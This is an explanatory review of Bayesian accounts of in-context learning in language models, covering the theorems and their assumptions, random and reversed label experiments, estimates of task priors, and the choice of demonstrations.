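### Testing the assumptions

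*In-Context Learning, In Context*, The Gradient's review of early research on the subject, reports that the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár criticized the analysis for making very strong assumptions about how the task in the prompt relates to the document distribution. He also argued that the task resembles few-shot sequence completion more than classification. Both criticisms seem right. In the theory, the output of a demonstration is just the next token that a document of that concept would contain. This suits "Albert Einstein was German", which could come from a biography. It suits a film review followed by the word "positive" less well, because reviews rarely end that way. The theory also doesn't explain how a model could learn such a task if no training document contained it.

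The Gradient's reviewer did not think this refuted the Bayesian account and allowed that it might still explain some forms of extrapolation. Huszár has continued to argue against the account, most recently for compositional tasks, which combine simpler ones, in a 2025 workshop paper with Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*.

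The proof also assumes that the true concept is among those the prior allows. An undated note called *A Research Question* gives an example where it isn't. Every training sequence uses two symbols, and the first appears with probability either 2/3 or 1/3. In the test sequence, the two symbols are equally likely. For an exact Bayesian, each appearance of the first symbol doubles the odds on 2/3, and each appearance of the second halves them. After 100 symbols, one symbol will typically lead by about ten, which makes the odds about 1,000 to 1. The Bayesian then predicts a frequency very close to 2/3 or 1/3, although simple counting would give something near 1/2. A trained network might do better or worse than this, because long, evenly balanced sequences are so rare in the training data that training hardly determines what it predicts for them.

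Delimiters are a more practical concern. The constant c₁ requires a line break to be reasonably likely after any state, but in real text a line break in the middle of a name is very unlikely. If c₁ were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the errors would add up to 18.4 nats, and a demonstration would need 24 tokens instead of 8. This probably overstates the problem, since line breaks in a sensible prompt come only after complete demonstrations. The proof also requires demonstrations to begin roughly as text begins after a delimiter under the true concept. The GINC prompts may not have met this requirement, but the networks learned from them anyway.

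The assumption of a perfect fit is harder to excuse. The Gradient also quotes an objection from the researcher Gabriel Poesia: even if a Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible error, other models with equally low error need not behave like it. The GINC results bear him out. These are for a vocabulary of 50 and 64 ten-token demonstrations:

| Network | Log loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
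|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but beat them on prompts by more than ten points. (The difference between those two transformers is within the margin of error.) Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM may be more like a hidden Markov model. If so, what a network does with a prompt depends on its design as well as on how well it has fitted the documents.

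In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), with Huszár as senior author, turned the objection into a theorem. They take the document distribution of Xie and colleagues and any tolerance, however small. For every sufficiently long prompt, they construct a second distribution whose KL divergence from the first is within the tolerance but whose top answer to the prompt is wrong. This is possible because such prompts are so rare. In the capitals example, answering a query about Turkey with the largest-city task adds 2.46 nats to the loss on that prompt. If only one training sequence in a billion is such a prompt, the mistake adds about 2.5 billionths of a nat to the average loss, which is too little to notice in a training curve.

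The theorem shows that these bad models exist, using a different one for each prompt length, but not that training tends to produce them. In a related experiment, Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it openings that broke the pattern, such as "abaa". It completed them with equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases. Two more networks, which received additional helpful or harmful training on such openings, reached the same test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. The first network's behaviour must therefore have come partly from the architecture and the training procedure, which the Bayesian theory leaves out.

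### Finite prompts and imperfect models

The main theorem of Xie and colleagues applies in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, whereas users supply perhaps five. Later theorists have tried to work out how many demonstrations are enough, and to allow for models that fit their training data imperfectly.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, drop the hidden Markov model and let each concept be almost any distribution over text. They prove a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With enough training and enough demonstrations in the prompt, the model's error rate comes as close as you like to the best possible, with as high a probability as you like. The amount of each required grows only polynomially as these targets tighten. The core of the proof is again that the likelihood ratio of a wrong concept to the right one shrinks exponentially.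 This remains true if the labels in the demonstrations are randomly flipped, so under these assumptions the inputs alone can identify the task.

The assumptions that Wies and colleagues call mild seem strong when numbers are put into them. Given the concept, the texts on either side of a line break must be nearly independent. The final theorem also requires a minimum margin between the best label and the others, which grows with the dependence between the texts. Since no margin can exceed 1, the theorem can apply only if knowing one paragraph never changes the probability of the next by more than about 15%. Two consecutive paragraphs about the same person would easily violate this. The proof also requires each demonstration to provide more than 8 log(1/c) nats of evidence, where c is at most the lowest probability that any character can have. With an alphabet of 100 characters, c is at most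 0.01, so each demonstration must provide at least 37 nats, but "Turkey: Ankara" provides about 2.5.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so models may learn from much weaker evidence. If they do, we can't use the theorem to explain why.

A simpler argument avoids distinguishability altogether. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, measure regret, the average extra log loss per demonstration compared with a predictor that knew the best concept from the start. The Bayesian mixture gives any sequence of outputs at least p(θ*) times the probability that θ* gives it, because θ* is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of demonstrations t gives

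regret ≤ log(1/p(θ*)) / t

In the capitals example, the largest-city task has a prior of 0.4, so not knowing the task can add at most 0.92 nats to the total loss, or 0.09 per demonstration over ten demonstrations. A task with a prior of one in a million can add up to 13.8 nats, which is 1.4 per demonstration over ten demonstrations but only 0.14 over a hundred. The bound holds however similar the concepts are, because two concepts that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions, so confusing them adds little loss. Because the bound limits only the total added loss, a model can have low regret without ever identifying the task.

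The results so far assume a perfectly trained model. For imperfect models, Wies and colleagues assume that training makes every next-token probability nearly right after every possible string. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and the construction by Reizinger and colleagues shows why, since a low average loss barely constrains a model's predictions after rare strings. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the average error over the training distribution. The part due to the network's limited capacity shrinks as the network gets deeper, and the part due to limited data shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. They then prove that the trained model's regret is at most the Bayesian regret plus a multiple of this error.

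The multiple includes a factor κ, the largest ratio of any prompt's probability in use to its probability in the training text. If some few-shot prompt is a billion times likelier in use, κ is at least a billion. The bound on the data error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens, so offsetting that κ would take a billion billion times as much text. Real models work with less. Xie and colleagues set out to explain how models can handle prompts that are improbable in the training text, but that same improbability makes κ so large that the guarantee is useless for realistic prompts.

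Other theorists have relaxed the assumptions in different ways. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes how Jiang replaces hidden Markov models with a broader family of sparse distributions, and how Jeon and colleagues split the error into a part from learning across tasks and a part from learning within one. The survey's general criticism is that such results apply to simplified networks and synthetic data, and that nobody knows how far they extend to ordinary models.

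*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (October 2025) divides the error most cleanly. Its tasks are regression problems, in which the model predicts a number, and error is the squared difference from the true value. The expected error is then exactly the sum of two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one, and better training can reduce it. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty an ideal Bayesian predictor still has after seeing the demonstrations, and only more demonstrations can reduce it.

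For a simplified transformer that averages its demonstrations, the paper proves that the Bayes gap shrinks with more and longer training prompts. It also proves that the error from not knowing which family of tasks the prompt comes from falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, as long as each new one favours the true family on average. The remaining error is bounded by the difficulty of learning a task within that family. If test inputs differ from training inputs, only the Bayes gap depends on the mismatch, and it grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

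The accompanying experiment trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions for which the exact posterior can be computed, then compared its error with that of the ideal Bayesian predictor. With enough training, the two errors stayed close. After a few demonstrations, the transformer's error was also close to that of a predictor that had been told which family the function came from. This match is much better evidence of Bayesian behaviour than rising accuracy, which almost any account of learning would predict.

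However, it is evidence about a different situation. The transformer was trained entirely on prompts generated in the same way as the test prompts. GPT-3 was trained on documents instead, and the theorems that address this difference assume either a perfect fit or conditions that real text is unlikely to meet.

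## The prior over tasks, and tasks outside it

The capitals example starts from a prior of 0.6 for capitals and 0.4 for largest cities. For a trained model, "the prior" means the starting probabilities that would lead an exact Bayesian to give the same answers as the model. Researchers have to infer these probabilities from the model's behaviour because they don't expect to find them written in its weights.

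The simplest way to estimate the prior is to show the model a demonstration that fits both tasks. Suppose that after "France: Paris", a model completes "Australia:" with "Canberra" with probability 0.56. If the capital task produces "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and the largest-city task with probability 0.05, the prior p for the capital task must satisfy 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.56, so p is 0.6. With a real model, though, we have to guess both the candidate tasks and the probability of each answer under each task, and a different guess would give a different prior.

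### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used ambiguous prompts to compare two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or subject. They tested both versions on reviews that separate the two rules, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how many answers followed each rule. Each prompt had sixteen demonstrations, and each comparison used three random sets of demonstrations and 1,200 test cases.

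Both davinci, the base version, and text-davinci-002 generally labelled reviews by sentiment, even when length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food" would have explained the labels equally well. They differed on MultiNLI, where the usual task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the labels could also mean "government document" or "fiction", davinci followed the genre in 87.9% of cases, while text-davinci-002, which had further training on instructions, did so in only 28.7%. That training probably explains much of the difference, although the two versions also had different pretraining data.

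These figures show which rule a model prefers but not how strongly. If the two rules are equally reliable, an exact Bayesian will choose the sentiment answer every time, whether it gives sentiment a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The strength of a preference can be measured by how much contrary evidence it takes to change the answers. Si and colleagues replaced eight of the sixteen demonstrations with ones that fit only the rule they wanted the model to use. With the likelihoods from the capitals example, eight such demonstrations would multiply the odds on that rule by 18⁸, or about 11 billion. In the experiment, they raised text-davinci-002's agreement with the genre rule only from 28.7% to 66.0%.

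Text-davinci-002 could tell government documents from fiction. When the researchers kept the ambiguous demonstrations but replaced 0 and 1 with words related to genre, agreement with the genre rule rose to 95.5%. So either the model starts with odds of billions to one against the genre rule or, as seems far more likely, it learns much less from each contradictory example than the two-task calculation assumes.

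### Priors fitted to learning curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, estimate the prior from how quickly a model improves as demonstrations accumulate. If every demonstration is equally informative, the probability of the right output after n demonstrations is

P(n) = Σ ρₘ pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘ pₘⁿ

where ρₘ is the prior of task m, and pₘ is the probability that task m gives to an output of the task being demonstrated. The denominator is the probability of n such outputs in a row, and the numerator is the probability of n + 1. This table applies the formula to the capitals example, assuming that every demonstration is as informative as "Turkey: Ankara":

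| Prior for the capital task | No demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

A lower prior delays the rise but leaves the ceiling at 0.90, because the ceiling depends on how reliable the capital task is. We can therefore estimate the prior and the ceiling separately from one curve. In practice, Arora and colleagues group the competing tasks together and multiply n by a fitted constant, which represents how much the model gets from each example.

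They first tried the method on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, in which the five concepts are equally likely. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with a typical error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law.

The Bayesian formula lost its advantage on seven instruction-tuned models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 405B. It and three non-Bayesian formulas all had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. A fitted prior is a parameter in one good description of the curve, and descriptions without a prior are about as good.

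The fitted prior can still be useful. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, the fitted prior for harmful answers was lower after training, but the posterior still rose to its ceiling when the prompt contained enough harmful demonstrations. This corresponds to moving down a row in the table, where the model needs more examples to reach the same posterior.

### Do the labels matter?

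If demonstrations only help a model identify a task it already knows, they might work even when their answers are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving each demonstration a random label from the task's label set, so a glowing review might be marked "negative". They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, two methods of scoring the answers, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the largest models on only six of the datasets. With sixteen demonstrations, random labels typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

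Their argument from this result runs roughly as follows:

1. Random labels give no information about which label belongs with which kind of input.
2. Models do nearly as well with random labels as with correct ones.
3. So the models must already know, from training, how inputs and labels go together.
4. Demonstrations nevertheless help, so they must supply something else that identifies the task.

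Further experiments suggested that the models use the kind of input, the set of possible labels and the format shown in the demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. With the ordinary scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Removing the inputs or the labels altogether left scores close to or below zero-shot levels. Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning a task means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They allowed that the models do learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the format and the kind of input.

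Whether models do nearly as well with random labels as with correct ones depends on the dataset and the scoring method. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracies. With the ordinary scoring method, accuracy fell by 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels they corrupted. In a task with two labels, where random labels are right half the time, this is a loss of about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to a high of 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. It was small mainly where the model did little better than chance even with correct labels, so accuracy had little room to fall. Min and colleagues had also relied heavily on a method that scores each label by how probable it makes the input, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong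 labels.

Accuracy can also hide the effect. Suppose a model considers two explanations of a set of labelled film reviews. Either the labels give the sentiment and are right 95% of the time, or somebody assigned them by tossing a coin. The coin-toss explanation has a prior probability of 0.01. Before any demonstrations, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right label for a new review. This falls to 0.85 after four demonstrations, two of them mislabelled, and to 0.55 after eight, four of them mislabelled. The model still considers the right label more likely, so its accuracy hasn't changed, but its log loss on a correctly labelled review has risen from 0.06 to 0.60 nats.

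Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found much the same pattern in real models. They tested the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window. For Llama 2 70B, random labels increased the log loss on every task, by 0.51 nats on SST-2 and 0.80 on AG News. In the Falcon models, random labels made predictions on SST-2 less certain, but only one model lost much accuracy. Random labels did more damage with more demonstrations and in larger models, so the effect would have been hard to see with sixteen demonstrations and mostly small models.

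### Learning a new pairing

Even if random labels had done no harm, that would show only that models don't *need* the labels for familiar tasks. Testing whether a model can learn from labels requires ones that are consistent but unexpected.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this by reversing labels, so that "positive" consistently meant negative. They used sixteen demonstrations per label and scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed demonstrations would score below 50%. text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained versions did not score significantly below chance. Those versions were better than the originals at learning meaningless labels like "foo" and "bar", so they hadn't lost the ability to learn from examples. The training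 seems instead to have strengthened their prior that "positive" means positive.

Kossen and colleagues agree that models can learn reversed labels, but they found that the predictions stay less certain than with ordinary labels and stop improving. They take this to mean that pretraining has a lasting effect that demonstrations can't overcome. A low prior for reversed labels can't explain the plateau, because an exact Bayesian's prior would matter less and less as examples accumulated. But the plateau could arise if people who reverse labels in the training text do so inconsistently. The reversed task would then be noisy, and even a model that had identified it with certainty should still make uncertain predictions. Instructions that announced the reversal helped at first and then made no difference, as you'd also expect if they raised the prior for the reversed task but didn't make the task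 less noisy.

Kossen and colleagues tested models on a task they could not have learned in training, which was to identify who had written each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. A model may well have learned in training how writing styles differ in general, but not which of these two people writes in which style. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that demonstrations never teach a relation between inputs and labels.

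Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that models do both *task recognition* and *task learning*, and that it helps to measure them separately. Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels but ignores which label goes with which input, so it still works when the labels are random. To isolate task learning, which does use the pairing, they removed the task instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt.

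They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. Task recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points (GPT-3) or 5 points (OPT). Task learning improved with larger models and more demonstrations. With sixteen demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with the real ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more strongly are worse at in-context learning.

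The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one is not always clear. A model that works out that "@" stands for positive reviews has learned that pairing, but it is also applying a concept of sentiment it already had. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. In the Bayesian view, both could be the same calculation if the prior is broad enough to include "label reviews by sentiment, using any two symbols". So the dispute about random labels is mostly about how broad the prior is, and it does little to settle whether models are Bayesian.

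In a 2026 experiment by Chung and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B did better with its own wrong geometry solutions than with the dataset's solutions. This gives some support to Min and colleagues' view that correct answers are not always what matters most. But the style of the reasoning changed along with the answers, so the result doesn't show that wrong answers do no harm.

### When a few examples do worse than none

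GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none, then much better with several. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, explain how this can happen even when a learner does exact Bayesian inference. In their model, each task multiplies an input by a weight w and adds noise. Familiar tasks come in groups, each with a typical weight and typical inputs. Within a group, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around the group's centre, so the prior as a whole is a mixture of Gaussians.

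Demonstrations then have two effects. *Re-weighting* gives more probability to groups whose typical inputs and outputs resemble the ones in the prompt. *Shifting* moves the centre of every group towards the weight that best fits the demonstrations. When the inputs are single numbers, the formula for shifting is

new centre = (old centre + δ Σxy) / (1 + δ Σx²)

where the sums run over the demonstrations, and δ is the variance of the weights within a group divided by the variance of the noise in the outputs. The prediction for a query is the query's value times the average of the new centres, each weighted by its group's new probability. If δ is small, shifting takes many examples, but re-weighting may need only a few. Re-weighting then corresponds roughly to task recognition and shifting to task learning.

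Here is a small case with invented numbers. One familiar group roughly doubles its inputs, so its centre is 2, and another returns roughly zero, so its centre is 0. The correct weight for this prompt is 0.5, which is closer to the second group. Unfortunately, every input in the prompt is 1, and an input of 1 is 2.1 times as likely in the doubling group. The outputs point the other way, but the noise has a variance of 4, so at first each one divides the odds on doubling by only about 1.3. Let δ be 0.02, and let the two groups have equal probability once the model has read the query:

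| Demonstrations | Probability of the doubling group | Centre of the doubling group | Centre of the zero group | Prediction (correct: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.12 | 1.64 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 1.16 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The first few demonstrations make the prediction worse because their inputs favour the wrong group. By the sixteenth, the model relies almost entirely on that group, and its predictions then improve only because the group's centre is moving. The model needs more than 64 demonstrations to do better than it did with none.

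Lin and Lee prove that the error must rise in this way at some point if the weights and inputs vary little enough within each group and the most misleading group gives worse predictions than the zero-shot guess. In their GPT-3.5 example, the prompt showed the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then asked "What is the color of banana?" The model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question, apparently because it took the task to be answering questions.

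With GPT-4, they used demonstrations of a biased version of addition and measured the answers against both the ordinary rule and the biased one:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if ordinary addition is correct | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Errors if the biased rule is correct | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

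With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly used ordinary addition, although every example contradicted it. Between two and eight examples, it switched to the biased rule. Lin and Lee predicted a similar pattern with random labels, which would first help a model find the familiar task and later mislead it as it began to fit them. When they extended Min and colleagues' experiment past 32 demonstrations on newer models, the error with random labels eventually rose.

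A misleading familiar task may have caused GPT-3's trouble with LAMBADA, but this evidence doesn't prove it, and the earlier explanations, too few examples or an unfamiliar layout, remain possible. The same uncertainty applies to Llama 3.3 70B, which did worse with two examples than with none in the 2026 comparison. If the examples suggested the wrong familiar task, the score should recover as more are added, and the wrong answers should be good answers to some other task.

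### Tasks that were not in the training data

In Lin and Lee's model, every weight has some prior probability, so enough demonstrations can teach any task of the right form. If the prior covered only the training tasks, demonstrations could not teach any others, as the earlier example with frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3 showed. Whether a trained network has the same limitation has to be tested experimentally.

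In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a list of eight weights, and the output is the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. They drew a fixed collection of tasks from a bell curve and trained a network only on those, with new inputs and noise every time. Then they gave it up to sixteen examples of a task outside the collection.

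They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. One has a prior confined to the training tasks. It measures how well each of them fits the examples and averages their weights accordingly, so it can never go far outside the collection. The other has the whole bell curve as its prior. For this problem, its predictions are those of *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits a line to the examples while keeping the weights small:

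w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds the outputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The formula contains no list of training tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the predictor confined to those tasks and did badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, it became more like ridge regression. The effect of further training changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the network more like the confined predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. Above it, more training made the network more like ridge regression, so it improved on new tasks but still fell short of the best possible score on the training tasks.

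Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't seem to explain the network's performance on new ones. The researchers replaced each training task in the confined predictor's prior with a small bell curve, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks, and the network still outperformed this predictor. The threshold also rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000 when the number of weights went from 8 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of weights.

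Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is true relative to the training tasks, but ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a broader prior. The results therefore count against the idea that a model's prior is just the distribution of tasks it was trained on, though the model may still behave like a Bayesian with some other prior. These results also make GINC's failure on new concepts less surprising, since its networks were trained on only five concepts.

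### Why a network might generalize at all

If a prior limited to the training tasks always gives a network a lower training loss, it is odd that training ever produces a broader one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training involves a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They call the predictor with the limited prior *memorizing* and the one with the broad prior *generalizing*, and they compare both with transformers on linear regression, a classification problem, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn.

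Suppose the training urns contain either 2/3 or 1/3 red balls, and 55 of the first 100 balls from a new urn are red. The memorizing predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the urn being 2/3 red, so it gives a probability of 0.67 that the next ball is red. The generalizing predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts, which makes the probability 56/102, or 0.55.

Wurgaft and colleagues use Bayes' rule a second time to decide between these predictors, with the two predictors as the hypotheses and the training data as the evidence. The prior favours the simpler predictor, and the evidence favours the one with the lower loss. The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it has to store all of them, so it gets more complex as tasks are added. The generalizing predictor's complexity doesn't depend on the number of tasks. At any point in training,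 the network's output should be close to an average of the two predictions, weighted by their current posteriors.

This explains two findings that had looked unrelated. A network trained on more tasks is more likely to generalize, because memorizing more tasks requires a more complex solution. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network often generalizes early in training and later switches to memorizing, because the lower loss from memorizing counts for more as the data accumulate, until it outweighs the added complexity. With only three free parameters, the theory predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly across different numbers of tasks and lengths of training, including combinations that weren't used in the fitting, without using their weights.

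Wurgaft and colleagues also predict, and find in experiments, that the time before a network goes back to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. This makes sense because additional tasks make memorizing more complex and also reduce its advantage, since a large enough collection covers the possibilities so well that the two predictors nearly agree.

This suggests a different explanation for the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, which they regard as a real change in how the network learns. When they trained a smaller network for four times as long, its threshold stayed at 2,000 to 4,000 tasks. But if the delay before memorization grows fast enough with the number of tasks, a network that would eventually memorize could look like one that never will, and no finite training run can rule this out.

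For a language model, the difference may not matter much, since users only care what the model does at the point where training stopped. A bigger obstacle is that applying these theories requires a count of the training tasks, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text. The number could be far above any such threshold, which would fit the success with private messages. But without a count, neither theory can predict which new tasks a language model can learn from its prompt.

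## How much evidence an example carries, and how to choose examples

In the capitals example, "Turkey: Ankara" raised the probability of the capital task from 0.6 to 0.96, while "France: Paris" left it where it was. The *log-likelihood ratio* measures this difference. For two tasks A and B, the evidence that an example provides for A over B is

log P(example | A) − log P(example | B)

With the likelihoods used earlier, "Turkey: Ankara" carries ln(0.9/0.05) = ln 18, or about 2.9 nats, in favour of capitals. "France: Paris" carries ln 1, which is zero, and "Turkey: Istanbul" carries −2.9 nats. Evidence from several examples adds up. The prior odds of 0.6 to 0.4 contribute another 0.4 nats, so after "Turkey: Ankara" the total is 3.3 nats, or odds of 27 to 1. (The KL divergence for Turkey, 2.46 nats, is lower because it averages over all the answers the capital task might give, including its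 occasional mistakes.)

So an example can be typical of a task, as "France: Paris" is, and still carry no evidence for that task over a rival one. The same example would be strong evidence against a different rival, such as naming a country's currency.

### Why the best examples may not make the best set

With only two tasks, the best set of examples is simply the ones that carry the most evidence individually. This stops being true when there are three. Suppose the task could also be to name a country's seat of government. This is usually the capital, but in the Netherlands it is The Hague, while Amsterdam is both the capital and the largest city. Let the priors be 0.5 for capitals, 0.3 for largest cities and 0.2 for seats of government, and keep the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.05:

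| Demonstrations | Capital | Largest city | Seat of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Turkey: Ankara | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Canada: Ottawa | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Netherlands: Amsterdam | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Ankara and Ottawa | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Ankara and Amsterdam | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Ankara and Ottawa are the two strongest examples, but they rule out the same alternative task, so the second adds almost nothing to the first. Amsterdam is weaker on its own, but pairing it with either of them works much better than pairing them with each other.

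The best set of examples also depends on the query. If the query is Bolivia, whose capital is Sucre and whose government sits in La Paz, the probability of "Sucre" is 0.66 after Ankara and Ottawa and 0.86 after Ankara and Amsterdam. For Australia, Ankara and Ottawa are slightly better (0.90 against 0.87), because Canberra is the likely answer under both the capital task and the seat-of-government task, so confusing the two does no harm. Even a learner that uses demonstrations only to identify the task can therefore benefit from examples chosen for each query. The benefit should shrink as the set grows, because a large and varied set rules out every rival task.

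### Teaching sequences

A *teaching sequence* for a function is a series of labelled examples that fits that function and no other in its class. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the shortest such sequences to test whether transformers learn faster from well-chosen examples. Their functions take a string of 0s and 1s and return a 0 or a 1. One class is the conjunctions, which return 1 only if certain bits have certain values.

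Take strings of ten bits and the rule "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1". A rule of this kind can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Five examples are enough to single out the right one:

1. An input that meets all three conditions has the label 1. This leaves 1,024 rules.
2. A second input meets the conditions but has the opposite value in each of the other seven bits. Its label is also 1, so none of those seven bits can matter, and 8 rules remain.
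3. Three more inputs each break a single condition and have the label 0. Each one shows that its condition is necessary, so the number of rules falls to 4, then 2, then 1.

Choosing the examples that individually rule out the most rules fails here too. An input labelled 1 rules out more than 98% of the 59,049 rules, compared with less than 2% for an input labelled 0, so this method would select only inputs labelled 1. But inputs labelled 1 always leave at least eight rules, however many are shown.

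Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts made of such examples. With random inputs, the transformers eventually mastered conjunctions but did no better than chance on sparse parities, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among a few particular bits is odd. When the prompts in training and testing began with a teaching sequence, the transformers were almost always right on the examples after it, for all five classes of function, including sparse parities. The parity result is less impressive than it sounds, because a teaching sequence can nearly reveal the answer. To teach which two bits count, you can show one input with only the first of them set to 1 and another with only the second.

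The transformers had to learn to use teaching sequences. One trained only on random examples needed further examples after a teaching sequence before it predicted accurately. An exact Bayesian would need no more, however its training examples were chosen, because only one rule fits the sequence. A transformer trained only on teaching sequences did badly on random examples, as you'd expect of a learner that assumes its examples were chosen to be helpful and so infers too much from the first few. A transformer trained on an equal mixture did nearly as well as possible with both kinds of prompt. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave open whether large language models can exploit especially informative examples on practical tasks.

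### Scoring examples with concept tokens

For a real task, nobody can write down the likelihood of an example under every rival. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, get around this by asking a small language model how strongly each example points to the task. Their method has three steps:

1. Add ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary for each task, and place them before every training input. Freeze the model's weights and adjust only the new tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network, until the model predicts the labels as well as it can. These *concept tokens* then stand for the task.
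2. Place the concept tokens after each candidate example, and compute the probability that the model gives them as a continuation. Divide this by the total for all the tasks in a comparison set.
3. Keep the k examples with the highest scores and use them for every query, in the same model or a different one.

(For sentiment, topic and emotion, they swap the roles of input and label, so that the model predicts the text from its label.)

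The justification starts from the posterior predictive. If θ is the right task, predictions are at their best when the posterior for θ is 1, so the aim is to find the set of examples e₁, …, e_k that makes this posterior as high as possible. Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent, which gives

P(θ | e₁, …, e_k) = P(θ | e₁) × … × P(θ | e_k) / P(θ)^(k−1)

The denominator is the same for every set of k examples, so the best set is the k examples with the highest individual scores. Without this shortcut, choosing four examples from 100 candidates would mean comparing 3.9 million sets.

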